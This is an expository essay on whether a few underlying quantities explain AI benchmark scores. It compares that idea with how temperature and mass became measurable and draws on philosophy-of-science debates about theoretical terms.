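# Theoretical constructs behind AI benchmark scores

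## What the thesis claims

In the study of artificial intelligence, theoretical constructs are underlying quantities that researchers posit to explain the test scores of AI systems and predict new ones. The tests are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. One benchmark, MMLU-Pro, has 12,257 questions in 14 domains, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. The idea that a few constructs lie behind many benchmarks is modeled on physics, where someone who knows the temperature and mass of a body can predict the readings of many very different instruments. If AI systems are like this, a few underlying quantities determine, within some error, how a system scores on many benchmarks, including ones that nobody has written yet.

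Suppose someone knows a model's scores on twenty benchmarks and has to predict its score on a twenty-first. She could guess the average of the twenty, or copy the score from the old benchmark that looks most like the new one. Either guess may turn out fine, but she has no reason to expect that it will. Her twenty scores may also be weaker evidence than they seem. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, suggests that twenty benchmarks with the same trend might amount to something like three data points, because most benchmarks are not very independent of each other. We would expect this overlap if all twenty scores depended on a few underlying quantities.

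### Scores and what lies behind them

Most of the systems at issue are language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During pretraining, the developer feeds the network text. At each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The average error of these predictions is the pretraining loss. Developers then usually train the network further on example answers and on rewards for good ones, which can change benchmark scores without adding parameters. The developer chooses the size of the network, the text and the amount of computation, but does not set the scores directly.

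A surface measure is a number that an evaluator reads directly from behaviour on a test, such as the percentage of correct answers. A theoretical construct is an unobserved quantity that a theory posits to explain and predict surface measures. Its statistical counterpart is the latent variable, an unobserved variable whose value a statistician estimates from observed scores. Statistical software can extract latent variables from almost any table of scores, so a latent variable may not correspond to a theoretical construct or to anything real. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, borrows a similar pair of terms from the science of measurement, calling a raw benchmark score an "instrument indication" and the capability that a researcher infers from it a "measurement outcome".

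*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues against treating a benchmark score as the quantity of interest, using an analogy with temperature. Imagine people who want to know the temperature of a cup of tea but have no theory of thermal expansion. They dip in whatever they have: some glass tubes of unknown liquid with one mark on each, a piece of chocolate, a couple of hands. Five of the eight indicators respond (the liquid passes the mark, the chocolate melts, somebody flinches), so they conclude that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. This number correlates with temperature, since hotter tea would set off more indicators. But a different collection of indicators would have given a different number, and the procedure doesn't extend to tea hotter than any they have tried. The paper argues that the same is true of a score of 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark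 of 12,500 competition problems.

The dependence on the collection is easy to see in a formula. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the average performance of a system π on a set of tasks as

Φ = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)],

where R is the result on task μ, E its expected value, and p(μ) the weight of that task in the test. The weights belong to whoever built the test. Take mazes, the running example of Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, and suppose an agent solves every maze up to ten squares wide and none above that. On a test of 80 small mazes and 20 large ones it scores 80%. Swap the proportions and it scores 20%, though the agent is the same. A report that it solves mazes up to ten squares wide would survive the swap. Burden calls this style of report capability-oriented, as against performance-oriented, and notes its price: the evaluator has to understand what makes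 an instance difficult.

### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

Psychologists had a version of this argument in the 1940s. Learning theorists used terms like "habit strength" and "drive" in their equations, and readers could not tell whether these terms referred to anything inside the animal. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) proposed separating two kinds of concept that their colleagues had confused.

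An intervening variable is shorthand for observed relations, calculated from observed quantities by a stated rule with nothing added. For example, to give the electrical resistance of a wire is just to state what current will flow at what voltage. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, instead posits an entity or process that nobody has observed, and so carries "surplus meaning" beyond the observations that support it.

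If the observed relations hold, the claims about an intervening variable are true, and the only question left is whether the variable is convenient. Claims about a hypothetical construct can be false even when the observed relations hold. For example, the assumption that a gas consists of tiny elastic particles can be used to derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, but the assumption can't be derived from the law.

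In AI, a weighted sum of a model's twenty benchmark scores is an intervening variable, so it would make no sense to accept the scores and deny the sum. A hypothetical construct would be something like a store inside the network that holds intermediate results during a long calculation. Such a store may or may not exist, but researchers could look for it. If they damaged it, the model should get worse at long calculations but not at recalling capital cities.

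MacCorquodale and Meehl also warn against using a term to summarize observations and then, without notice, using it to name their cause. Their example is "libido", which in psychoanalytic theory is at first a general name for sexual needs, but a few pages later is something that flows, hits dams and turns into anxiety. "Reasoning ability" can shift in the same way, from a name for good scores on reasoning benchmarks to the explanation of those scores.

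Intervening variables can still be useful, and there can be real discoveries about them. An engineer who measures a wire's resistance at one voltage can predict the current at another without assuming anything about electrons. Scientists can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits, the deflection of a needle or the hydrogen it separates out of water. That these methods give the same result is a fact about the world, not a matter of definition. It would be a similar discovery if quite different benchmarks gave the same value for some ability in a model.

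### The thesis as a formula

The thesis can now be put in one line:

**score of model m on benchmark b = f_b(Q_m) + error**

Q_m is a short list of quantities that describe the model and stay the same across benchmarks. The curve f_b depends only on the benchmark. The error term covers everything else, including luck, odd wording, and a few test questions that leaked into the training text.

Without restrictions, the formula can fit any set of scores. If Q may be as long as the list of benchmarks, the scores themselves can serve as Q. If the curves may take any shape, one arbitrary serial number per model is enough, because each curve can map serial number 17 to whatever model 17 scored. The thesis has content only if Q is much shorter than the list of benchmarks, the curves are simple (for example, smooth and rising), and the error stays small on scores left out of the fitting.

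Researchers fill in the formula in different ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the basic linear version, x = Lf + e, in which x is the list of observed scores, f a shorter list of constructs, L a table of weights and e the error. Another version comes from item response theory, a family of models in which the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. Its simplest member, the Rasch model, gives a system of ability θ the following chance of success on an item of difficulty d:

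p = exp(θ − d) / (1 + exp(θ − d)).

A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of answering items with d = 0 correctly, 27% for items with d = 2 and 12% for items with d = 3, so the same θ gives quite different expected scores on different items.

The example also shows that Q alone is not enough to predict a model's score on the twenty-first benchmark. Even if a researcher knows that θ = 1, the score could be anywhere from near zero to near 100%, depending on how hard the new items are. She can measure their difficulty by giving the benchmark to other models whose ability she already knows. Working out the difficulty from the tasks themselves is much harder, but would cover a benchmark that no model has ever taken. Voudouris and colleagues complain that Rasch-type models don't help with this second method when researchers fit them to scores alone. In such a fit, a high difficulty means only that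 many systems failed the item. Researchers can't tell from it why the systems failed or how to write another item that is just as hard.

### Summary, prediction and cause

People who accept the formula may still disagree about what it commits them to. The most modest reading is that Q summarises known scores. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) cites a typical result, a factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks. Factor analysis explains correlations among many scores by a few latent variables plus error specific to each score. In this case, three latent variables, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, accounted for a high proportion of the differences between models. Taken by itself, this result describes only those 29 models and 27 tasks.

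A stronger reading is that Q predicts unseen scores. This is the reading that matters for the puzzle, and Burden thinks prediction is the whole point, because calling a system fit for a purpose means predicting that it will do acceptably on future instances of the task.

The strongest reading of the thesis is that Q causes the scores, so changing Q while holding everything else fixed would change them. Showing that Q predicts the scores does not establish this, because a barometer predicts storms without causing them. Prediction is enough for many purposes, such as when a buyer wants to know how a finished model will do on a new test. But a developer who wants to know which scores will move after a change in training needs to know what causes them.

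*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes the causal position of the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Freiesleben finds this hard to defend for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and because researchers who look inside networks have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. He prefers the older view of Cronbach and Meehl (1955), whose paper set out construct validity (the degree to which a test measures the construct its users claim it measures). On that view, a construct gets its meaning from a web of relations to other constructs and to observations, and nobody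 has to settle whether it exists.

Perrier, by contrast, hypothesises that "stable, latent attributes of AI systems exist" and counts the predictive success of a measurement model as evidence that its construct is real. Such success can't prove the construct is real, because a false hypothesis can imply true regularities, as MacCorquodale and Meehl point out about gases. But Perrier claims only evidence, which seems fair enough, especially where the predictions extend well beyond the data used for the estimate.

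### Four tests for a candidate

A proposed construct should do the following:

1. **Be measurable without the benchmark it predicts.** Otherwise the prediction runs in a circle. Voudouris and colleagues make a related demand about task difficulty, which evaluators should define before they test the system and independently of how it performs.
2. **Predict benchmarks not used to estimate it.** This separates prediction from summary.
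3. **Hold for new kinds of model.** Burden's comparison is an intelligence test that works well on people and then goes to a dog. The dog scores zero, partly because it cannot read.
4. **Say what happens to scores when someone changes it.** This is where the causal reading gets its trial.

Parameter count clearly passes the first test, because one can count parameters without running a benchmark. Perrier puts it on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model has twice as many parameters as another. Parameter count may also predict scores well among models that a developer built to one recipe in several sizes. Outside such a family, models with the same parameter count can score very differently. For example, a network has as many parameters before training, when their values are random and it answers at chance, as it does after training.

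Parameter count has some claim to pass the fourth test, since a developer can build a larger network and see what happens. But parameter count is a design setting, and the thesis is about what results from such settings. Similarly, a wire's thickness strongly affects its resistance, as do its length and metal, but thickness is a different quantity from resistance. *AI Cartography* (2026) separates size from ability in its statistics. It gives each language model a list of latent abilities, estimates the effect of size on each ability as a separate term, and allows models of the same size to differ.

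The average of all known scores is a crude intervening variable with roughly the opposite profile. It fails the first test for every benchmark that goes into it. It may do passably on the second because scores tend to rise and fall together, but its forecast for the twenty-first benchmark is the same whether that benchmark is easy or nearly impossible. It applies to new kinds of model only in the sense that anyone can compute it for them. It fails the fourth test because the only way to change an average is to change one of the scores.

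A leaderboard rank is weaker still because it gives only the order of the models, so the gap between first and second place may be tiny or huge. A model's rank can also fall without any change to the model, when a competitor releases a better one.

Averages and ranks can still be useful evidence about a construct. More refined summaries, such as the single-number Epoch Capabilities Index published by the research organisation Epoch AI, need a closer look before anyone groups them with averages.

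### Who has stated it

The thesis seems to have no founding text. Its longest-running version in AI is the programme that the computer scientist Hernández-Orallo calls ability-oriented evaluation. He starts from the idea that specialised and general systems need different tests. A chess program or a translation system has a clear task, so measuring its performance on that task is enough. An assistant or a household robot will meet tasks that nobody listed in advance, so its evaluators need to know what it is able to do or learn to do. He defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows individuals to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. The ability is necessary but not sufficient for those tasks, as spatial ability is for driving a car. He calls the tasks instruments and the abilities constructs.

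His best cautionary example is a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 to answer particular kinds of IQ question they had seen beforehand. It averaged an IQ of 96 across twelve tests, which is within the normal human range, but nobody would use that score to predict how the program would do at anything else. The construct had been estimated from human test-takers and did not transfer to a new kind of subject, so it failed the third test above.

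The programme now goes by several names. Burden lists "feature-oriented" and "construct-oriented" evaluation alongside his own term, "capability-oriented". It has also become more detailed. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo proposes a taxonomy of 14 abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) compares a profile of a system's abilities with a profile of what each task demands, so Q_m in the formula becomes a list with one entry per ability.

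Perrier's proposal is more formal and less committed to any particular list. He wants researchers who report a measurement of AI to declare what they are measuring, which relations among systems the numbers preserve, and which changes of scale would leave the meaning intact. A single scale can represent the relation "at least as capable as" only if that relation puts all systems in one consistent order. Perrier concedes that it may not, since two systems can each be better than the other in some respects. Q would then need more than one entry. His paper outlines a programme and does not estimate any construct for an actual system.

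Another version of the thesis is closer to physics. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, with simple mathematical laws for coarse, aggregate properties of networks and their training. Performance is among the properties it is meant to characterise. To derive a score on the twenty-first benchmark from these laws, someone would still have to supply the curve f_b.

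Voudouris and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, are the most demanding of the group. They hold that capabilities are dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. Just as one measures fragility by varying the force on the glass and recording when it breaks, one should measure a capability by varying whatever makes a task harder and recording how the chance of success falls. They admit that nobody yet knows which features of a mathematical problem make it hard for a language model. They compare this to the early days of thermometry, when researchers had the wrong theory of heat but made progress because they had stated their assumptions clearly enough to correct them.

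## How temperature and mass became measurable quantities

Early researchers on heat could see mercury rise in a glass tube, but they could not observe its temperature directly. To convert the mercury's height into a temperature, they had to know how mercury expands as it warms. To learn that, they had to record its volume at a series of known temperatures, and they needed a thermometer to know those temperatures.

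The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this circle the "problem of nomic measurement" in his 2004 book on how scientists got out of it. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, states the problem in general form. Someone who wants to measure a quantity X but can observe only another quantity Y needs a law X = f(Y). She can't test that law without values of X obtained another way, and she has none.

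The choice of fluid made a large practical difference. Suppose an instrument-maker fills one thermometer with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, marks each at 0 in freezing water and at 100 in boiling water, and divides the space between into equal degrees. The three must agree at 0 and 100, but they differ in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. Anyone who thinks that a body has a real temperature must hold that at most one of these readings is right, and needs a way to find out which, if any. The alternatives are to say that each fluid defines its own kind of temperature, or to pick one fluid by convention.

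### From sensation to numbers

People first judged temperature by touch, which puts bodies in a rough but unreliable order. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

Machin (2024), in *Evolution of temperature measurement*, traces the first thermoscopes to the late 1500s. A thermoscope, such as a bulb of air on a tube of liquid, shows which of two bodies is hotter but not by how much. People had reason to trust it because it agreed with touch in the obvious cases, showing that a fire was hot and snow was cold. They could then trust it over touch in less obvious cases, such as lukewarm water, which feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one.

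To compare readings from different instruments, makers also needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. In the early 1700s, according to *Eighteenth-Century Development of Temperature Scales*, makers filled thermometers with air, alcohol, mercury or linseed oil, and were still using fixed points as different as freezing water and melting butter. Daniel Fahrenheit was the first maker whose thermometers all matched, on a scale he could reproduce. He took his upper point, 96, from the mouth of a healthy person.

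A thermoscope is enough to check a fixed point, since the experimenter only has to see whether the fluid returns to the same mark each time. The temperature at which water boils turned out to vary. According to the NYU notes, in one case pure water at normal atmospheric pressure did not boil until 112.2°C.

### De Luc's mixtures

Two good fixed points still left open what should happen between them. In 1772 the natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc published a way to get known intermediate temperatures without a thermometer, by mixing hot and cold water. If someone mixes m₁ kilograms of water at temperature t₁ with m₂ kilograms at t₂ in an insulated vessel, the mixture should settle at the weighted average:

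t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

On De Luc's scale, melting ice was 0 and boiling water was 80. Mixing one kilogram of ice-cold water with one of boiling water should therefore give (0 + 80)/2 = 40, and mixing three kilograms of ice-cold water with one of boiling water should give 80/4 = 20. De Luc's mercury thermometer read 38.6 for the first mixture and 18.9 for the second. Other fluids were further off at a calculated 40, where olive oil read 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water only 19.2. De Luc was delighted and wrote that nature had certainly provided mercury for making thermometers.

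But the formula assumes that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. Suppose instead that, on a scale from 0 to 100, a kilogram of water takes 1 unit of heat per degree below 50 and 1.1 units per degree above. A kilogram of boiling water then releases 55 units in cooling to 50, while a kilogram of freezing water needs only 50 units to warm to 50. The remaining 5 units warm the two kilograms further, to about 52.3. A perfect thermometer would therefore read 52.3 and fail De Luc's test, while an inaccurate one that read 50 would pass. To find out whether water behaves like this, we would have to measure the heat per degree at different temperatures, which requires a thermometer we already trust.

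### Heat, temperature and caloric

De Luc's method treats heat and temperature as different quantities, and melting ice shows why this is necessary. Melting a kilogram of ice at 0°C takes about 79 units of heat, where one unit warms a kilogram of water by one degree. Mixing a kilogram of water at 79°C with a kilogram of water at 0°C gives two kilograms at about 39.5°C. Using ice at 0°C instead of the cold water gives two kilograms of water at 0°C, because the 79 units of heat from the hot water melt the ice without warming it.

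The figure of 79 is a slightly corrected version of one from the chemist Joseph Black. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) argues that Black's work, around 1760, allowed people to distinguish a thermometer, which registers differences in amount, from a thermoscope, which registers only order.

Many researchers explained such facts by caloric, a substance that was either heat itself or its cause, but they disagreed about how it worked. The followers of William Irvine held that the caloric in a body equals its heat capacity times its absolute temperature. On this view, ice has to take in caloric as it melts because its capacity grows, much as a bucket that gets wider needs more water to keep the same level. The chemist Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier and others held that some caloric combines with the particles of a body and that only the remaining "free" caloric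 affects a thermometer.

The two schools corrected De Luc in opposite directions. René-Just Haüy, following Lavoisier, argued in 1803 that mixtures must be cooler than De Luc had calculated, while John Dalton, following Irvine, argued in 1808 that they must be hotter. The dispute could not be settled because nobody could measure the amount of combined caloric in a body.

Caloric theory had real successes all the same. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to derive the law of gases. He assumed that gas molecules repel each other because of the free caloric they hold. If ρ is the density of the gas and c the free caloric in each molecule, the pressure is

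P = K₁ρ²c².

Laplace took temperature to be the density of caloric in the space between the molecules, which gave him

T = K₂ρc².

Dividing the first equation by the second gives P = KρT, where K is a constant. Density is inversely proportional to volume V, so P is proportional to T/V. The volume of a gas at constant pressure is therefore proportional to its temperature. This is very nearly true of real gases, although caloric does not exist.

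Irvine's version did much worse when its supporters tried to measure its central quantity, because almost every experiment gave a different answer. If a body's caloric is its capacity times its absolute temperature, then dividing the heat of melting by the change in capacity should give the number of degrees from the melting point down to absolute zero. Irvine's data on ice and water put absolute zero at −900°F. Dalton's figures ran from −4,000°F to −11,000°F, and those of Lavoisier and Laplace from −600°C to −14,000°C.

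### Regnault asks for less

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, a property he called comparability. The test presupposes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one is wrong.

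Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed, even though they had the same fixed points. When his air thermometer read 250°C, four of them gave readings between 250.05°C and 253.00°C. When it read 350°C, one made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C. They disagreed because the glass expands along with the mercury, and each kind of glass expands differently.

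Air passed the test when Regnault filled two thermometers with it at quite different pressures and their readings stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C. But a thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide, then called sulphurous acid gas, differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at 320°C.

Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that Regnault had not proved the air thermometer correct. If every maker squared the numbers on his air thermometers, they would still agree with each other. Regnault had also used mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus to correct for a little air in the connecting tubes, even though his own results counted against mercury. Chang defends this on the grounds that the correction was small and that Regnault judged the apparatus by whether its final readings agreed.

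Comparability can also fail to single out one type of thermometer. Two types might each be perfectly consistent and still disagree with each other, or no type might pass. Regnault was lucky that only one of the main types he tested clearly passed.

### An absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought the air thermometer was good enough for practice but not for theory. Its scale depended on one particular substance, so Thomson, in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), described it as "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He found an alternative in the theory of steam engines. In 1824 Sadi Carnot had compared heat falling from a hot body to a cold one with water falling over a wheel, and had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine runs on steam or air.

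In 1848, Thomson proposed a temperature scale that defined a degree by work. A unit of heat that falls by one degree in a perfect engine produces the same amount of work anywhere on the scale. With 0 and 100 kept at the freezing and boiling points of water, 200°C on the air thermometer became about 180 on the new scale. The coldest possible state was infinitely many degrees below zero.

Carnot's argument assumed that heat passes through the engine undiminished, as water passes over a wheel. Thomson still believed this in 1848, when he wrote in the same paper that turning heat into work was "probably impossible". In a footnote, he mentioned the contrary view of James Joule, who had produced heat by friction. Fifty years earlier, Count Rumford had boiled water using only the friction from boring a cannon. By 1851 Joule had convinced Thomson, whose *On the dynamical theory of heat* took it as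 established that heat "is not a substance". An engine turns some of the heat it takes in into work and releases the rest.

Thomson had to redo his scale, and in 1854 he defined it by the heat that a perfect engine takes in and gives out:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

For example, a perfect engine running between boiling water and melting ice takes in about 1.366 units of heat for every unit it gives out, so the boiling point is 1.366 times the freezing point. If the two are 100 degrees apart, the freezing point is 100/0.366, or about 273, and the boiling point is about 373.

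The 1848 and 1854 scales put bodies in the same order, and neither refers to any particular substance, but they space the degrees quite differently. The choice between them was partly a matter of convenience. Joule had suggested that the second scale would nearly match an air thermometer with its zero at the point where the gas would have no pressure.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and Joule forced gases through a narrow opening to find out how closely the air thermometer followed the new scale. An ideal gas would keep its temperature, but a real gas usually cools slightly, and the size of the temperature change shows how far the gas departs from the ideal. They concluded that the air thermometer was never more than about 0.4 degrees off between 0°C and 300°C.

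These corrections were a little circular, because they used air-thermometer readings in place of absolute temperatures. Later researchers corrected the thermometer, used the corrected readings to work out a better correction, and repeated the process. Chang thinks that measurement generally improves this way, and that asking for a full justification of each step is a mistake. He also holds that an abstract quantity like absolute temperature has no values until somebody finds a successful way to measure it. Realists can also accept this procedure, but they would find that last claim too strong and say that the boiling point was 1.366 times the freezing point before Thomson was born.

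### One number for collisions, springs and balances

Isaac Newton defined mass as quantity of matter, the product of a body's volume and its density. Since density is mass per unit of volume, this definition is circular too. In an 1867 paper, the physicist Ernst Mach proposed defining mass only by the accelerations that bodies give each other. The paper was rejected, according to Physics Today's *Ernst Mach on bodies and buckets*.

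If two bodies A and B act on each other and on nothing else, they accelerate in opposite directions. Mach defined the ratio of their masses as the inverse ratio of these accelerations:

m_B/m_A = a_A/a_B.

Suppose A accelerates at 6 metres per second squared and B at 2. Then B has three times the mass of A. If A is the standard kilogram, B has a mass of 3 kg.

So far this is only a definition, but Mach saw that its usefulness depends on facts. One is that the ratio stays at 3 whether the bodies act on each other through a spring, a magnet or an electric charge. Another is that the ratios are consistent with each other. If B has three times the mass of A, and C has six times, then C should have twice the mass of B, though logic doesn't guarantee this.

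Mach argued that if two bodies each have the same mass as a third, they must have the same mass as each other. He considered three elastic balls, A, B and C, on a frictionless ring. If A and B acted as equals, and B and C acted as equals, but C acted as heavier than A, the balls could pass a push around the ring and gain speed on every lap. This would contradict what people know about motion.

Given these facts, we can use the single number 3 to predict the results of very different experiments. If A hits B at 4 metres per second and sticks to it, the pair moves off at 4/(1 + 3) = 1 metre per second. On the same spring, B takes √3 (about 1.7) times as long as A to complete an oscillation. B balances three copies of A on a pair of scales, because gravity gives all bodies in one place the same acceleration.

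The experimenter also has to know something about each set-up, such as the speed of the collision or the stiffness of the spring. These correspond to the curve f_b in the formula for benchmark scores. But she can measure the stiffness once with a known mass and then use the spring to find the mass of any other body.

Physicists also had to distinguish mass from the more familiar quantity of weight, as they had to distinguish temperature from heat. Christiaan Huygens wrote about weights where a modern physicist would write about masses. Physicists needed a separate concept of mass only after they found that gravity can accelerate the same body differently in different places, which they first learned from Jean Richer's pendulum observations of 1671–1673. Moving a body between such places changes its reading on a spring scale but not how it behaves in a collision.

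### Why these constructs lasted

Agreement between instruments counts for more when the instruments have little in common. Two mercury thermometers made with the same kind of glass will agree and can share the same error. The expansion of air and a calculation about heat engines gave nearly the same scale, which was much stronger evidence for temperature, since there is no obvious reason for them to match unless they depend on one underlying quantity.

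Laws that connect several phenomena help too, but caloric shows that they aren't enough. Laplace could derive the gas law from caloric, and Carnot used it to find his principle about engines, but nobody could consistently measure how much caloric a body contained. When physicists gave up caloric, they kept temperature, because they could measure it without settling what heat was. They also kept the gas law and a revised version of Carnot's principle.

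Constructs also have to work outside the range where people first measured them. The mercury in a thermometer freezes in extreme cold and the glass melts in a furnace, so potters and metalworkers needed other instruments. Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, and got lower temperatures for red heat. According to the NYU notes, each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Even Regnault's comparisons stopped at about 340°C, so using an air thermometer in a kiln meant assuming that the agreement would continue at higher temperatures.

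### Variables that a machine finds

Wedgwood's critics knew what they were trying to measure, but physicists now sometimes get a variable from a machine-learning system with no theory of what it stands for. In *Certifying Learned Variables*, Freeborn (2026) asks when physicists may treat such a variable as a real part of the physics. He calls a variable "effective" if its relation to the behaviour it predicts holds under every change that ought not to matter, and a "proxy" if the relation does not hold under some such change. A program that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background uses a proxy. It can classify every test photograph correctly and still misclassify a wolf photographed indoors.

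More tests of the same kind would not reveal the role of the snow. For Freeborn, a variable is "certified" only when there is good reason to expect its relation to hold across a range of changes specified in advance and on independent grounds. If researchers define the range afterwards as the cases where the variable worked, the variable cannot fail.

His example of success is the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up or down. A neural network learned to compress small blocks of the grid while keeping information about distant parts. It rediscovered a standard rule, which assigns each block the direction of most of its spins. The researchers used this rule to estimate a number that describes how correlations grow near the magnet's critical temperature. They got 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1.

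This is only one result, but physicists also have a theory, the renormalization group, that specifies which changes affect such numbers. For instance, they depend on the number of dimensions but not on the shape of the grid. A mathematical result also explains why this kind of training should find the right variable. Together, the theory and the mathematical result give researchers reason to expect the training to work on magnets they have not tried.

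Freeborn's other case is a liquid that turns into glass as it cools. A learned variable called softness, which is a weighted sum of measurements of a particle's surroundings, predicts which particles are about to move. In simulations, about 90% of the particles that were about to move had positive softness. Softness also seems to track the energy barrier that a particle must overcome to move.

But physicists disagree about why liquids turn to glass, and they have no accepted theory of which differences between materials should matter. In a 2024 study, Swain, Ridout and Nemenman applied the procedure to an artificial model whose true barrier they knew. With realistic amounts of data, the procedure underestimated the barrier, although its predictions stayed accurate. Freeborn concludes that softness is uncertified, and nobody knows yet whether it is a proxy.

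### What this would demand of a quantity for AI

By this standard, researchers would need at least two ways to measure a theoretical construct for AI, using different questions and different methods, and the results would have to agree. They would also need a law that connects the construct to several kinds of score and holds for models stronger than those used to find it. These requirements overlap with the four tests above, but Freeborn adds that researchers should state in advance which changes to a model ought to leave the law intact. Otherwise, a variable that predicts scores well on today's models might turn out to be like softness or caloric.

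The analogy is weakest on this point. Regnault could refill a bulb with air and expect the air to expand as it had the year before. AI developers release new models every few months, often with a different design or new training methods, and sometimes they train on material that resembles the benchmarks. No theory specifies which of these changes should make no difference.

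## The argument for looking for constructs

Physicists found temperature and mass after long searches that could have failed, and AI researchers have no guarantee of doing as well. The argument that they should look anyway has four premises:

1. A score on one benchmark gives no information about a different task unless we assume something about what the two have in common.
2. Scores on different benchmarks tend to vary together, so a smaller number of variables may account for them.
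3. A variable that appears in several independent laws allows predictions where nobody has a score yet.
4. Other sciences found variables of this kind by revising their theories and their measurements in turn.

Therefore, it is worth looking for such variables in AI.

This conclusion is modest, since a search can be worthwhile and still fail. But all four premises face objections, one of which, if correct, would make constructs unnecessary even where they exist.

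### From one task to another

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Nguyen discusses ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Few people need a program that sorts pictures into exactly ImageNet's categories. People value a high score because they take it as evidence that the program can handle other images. This assumes that the program succeeds by recognising the objects, which may be false. Like the program that told wolves from huskies by the snow, some image classifiers rely on the background, and are much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than a cow on a beach.

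The first premise therefore seems right, but the assumption it requires can be much weaker than assuming a construct. Suppose a researcher notices that past models with high scores on benchmark A also had high scores on benchmark B. She can predict the next model's score on B from its score on A by assuming only that it will resemble the past models, without naming an ability behind both scores.

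Some psychologists thought this was all anyone should do. Clark Hull raised the question of why anyone should "use several equations where one would do" if observable conditions are already securely linked to observable results. B. F. Skinner argued that if an observable event determines a hidden state, and the hidden state determines behaviour, then the event and the behaviour must be lawfully related, so psychologists can study that relation and ignore the hidden state.

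Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, turned this into a general argument that theoretical terms are unnecessary. If the terms serve their purpose, they connect observations with other observations, and a law that connects the observations directly could replace them. If they don't serve their purpose, the theory doesn't need them.

His example is floating. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" mentions only observable things, but some heavy woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better law is that a solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, which is its weight divided by its volume, is lower than the liquid's. But we could drop this theoretical term and make the same predictions by saying that a body floats if its weight divided by its volume is less than the same quotient for the liquid.

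Specific gravity is easy to drop because it can be defined in terms of things we can measure. Most theoretical terms can't be defined this way, but the logician William Craig proved that, under very mild conditions, any theory has a counterpart that uses only observational terms and has the same observational consequences.

Hempel accepts Craig's theorem but not the conclusion. Craig's counterpart has infinitely many axioms and amounts to a list of the theory's observational consequences. Craig himself wrote that such axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". Hempel also points out that scientists use theories to make predictions that are only probable, which Craig's method can lose.

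Suppose a simple theory states that all white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, burns the skin, and catches fire in air above 30°C. The theory doesn't state that everything with the first five properties is white phosphorus, so no observation about a lump follows logically from any other. Craig's counterpart is therefore empty. But a chemist who finds a lump with all five properties will reasonably infer that it is white phosphorus and keep it below 30°C.

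Philosophers later disputed whether this makes theoretical terms logically indispensable. *On Hempel on Hempel* reports that Hempel himself came to call the picture of theories he had relied on, in which rules connect abstract axioms to observations, "misleading in several respects". The example still shows how a theoretical concept can be useful. The chemist could have learned a direct rule that lumps with these five symptoms catch fire, but only if somebody had watched such lumps burn. The concept of white phosphorus lets her combine one person's findings about its smell with another's about its ignition.

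Cronbach and Meehl (1955) make this point more practically in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. If a test correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, a psychologist can use it to predict sweaty palms without any construct. But people also ask counsellors to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has tried the test, so counsellors have to rely on what psychologists know about anxiety in general. A researcher who wants to predict scores on a new benchmark has the same problem.

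### A predictor without constructs

Hempel's dilemma has a modern form in machine learning. Someone could train a program on past results and descriptions of the models and benchmarks, then have it predict the missing scores. Such a program is finite, unlike Craig's list of axioms, and its predictions are probable rather than certain, so neither of Hempel's main replies counts against it. The accuracy of these programs is an empirical question, and a buyer who only wants a forecast may sensibly prefer an accurate program to an elegant theory.

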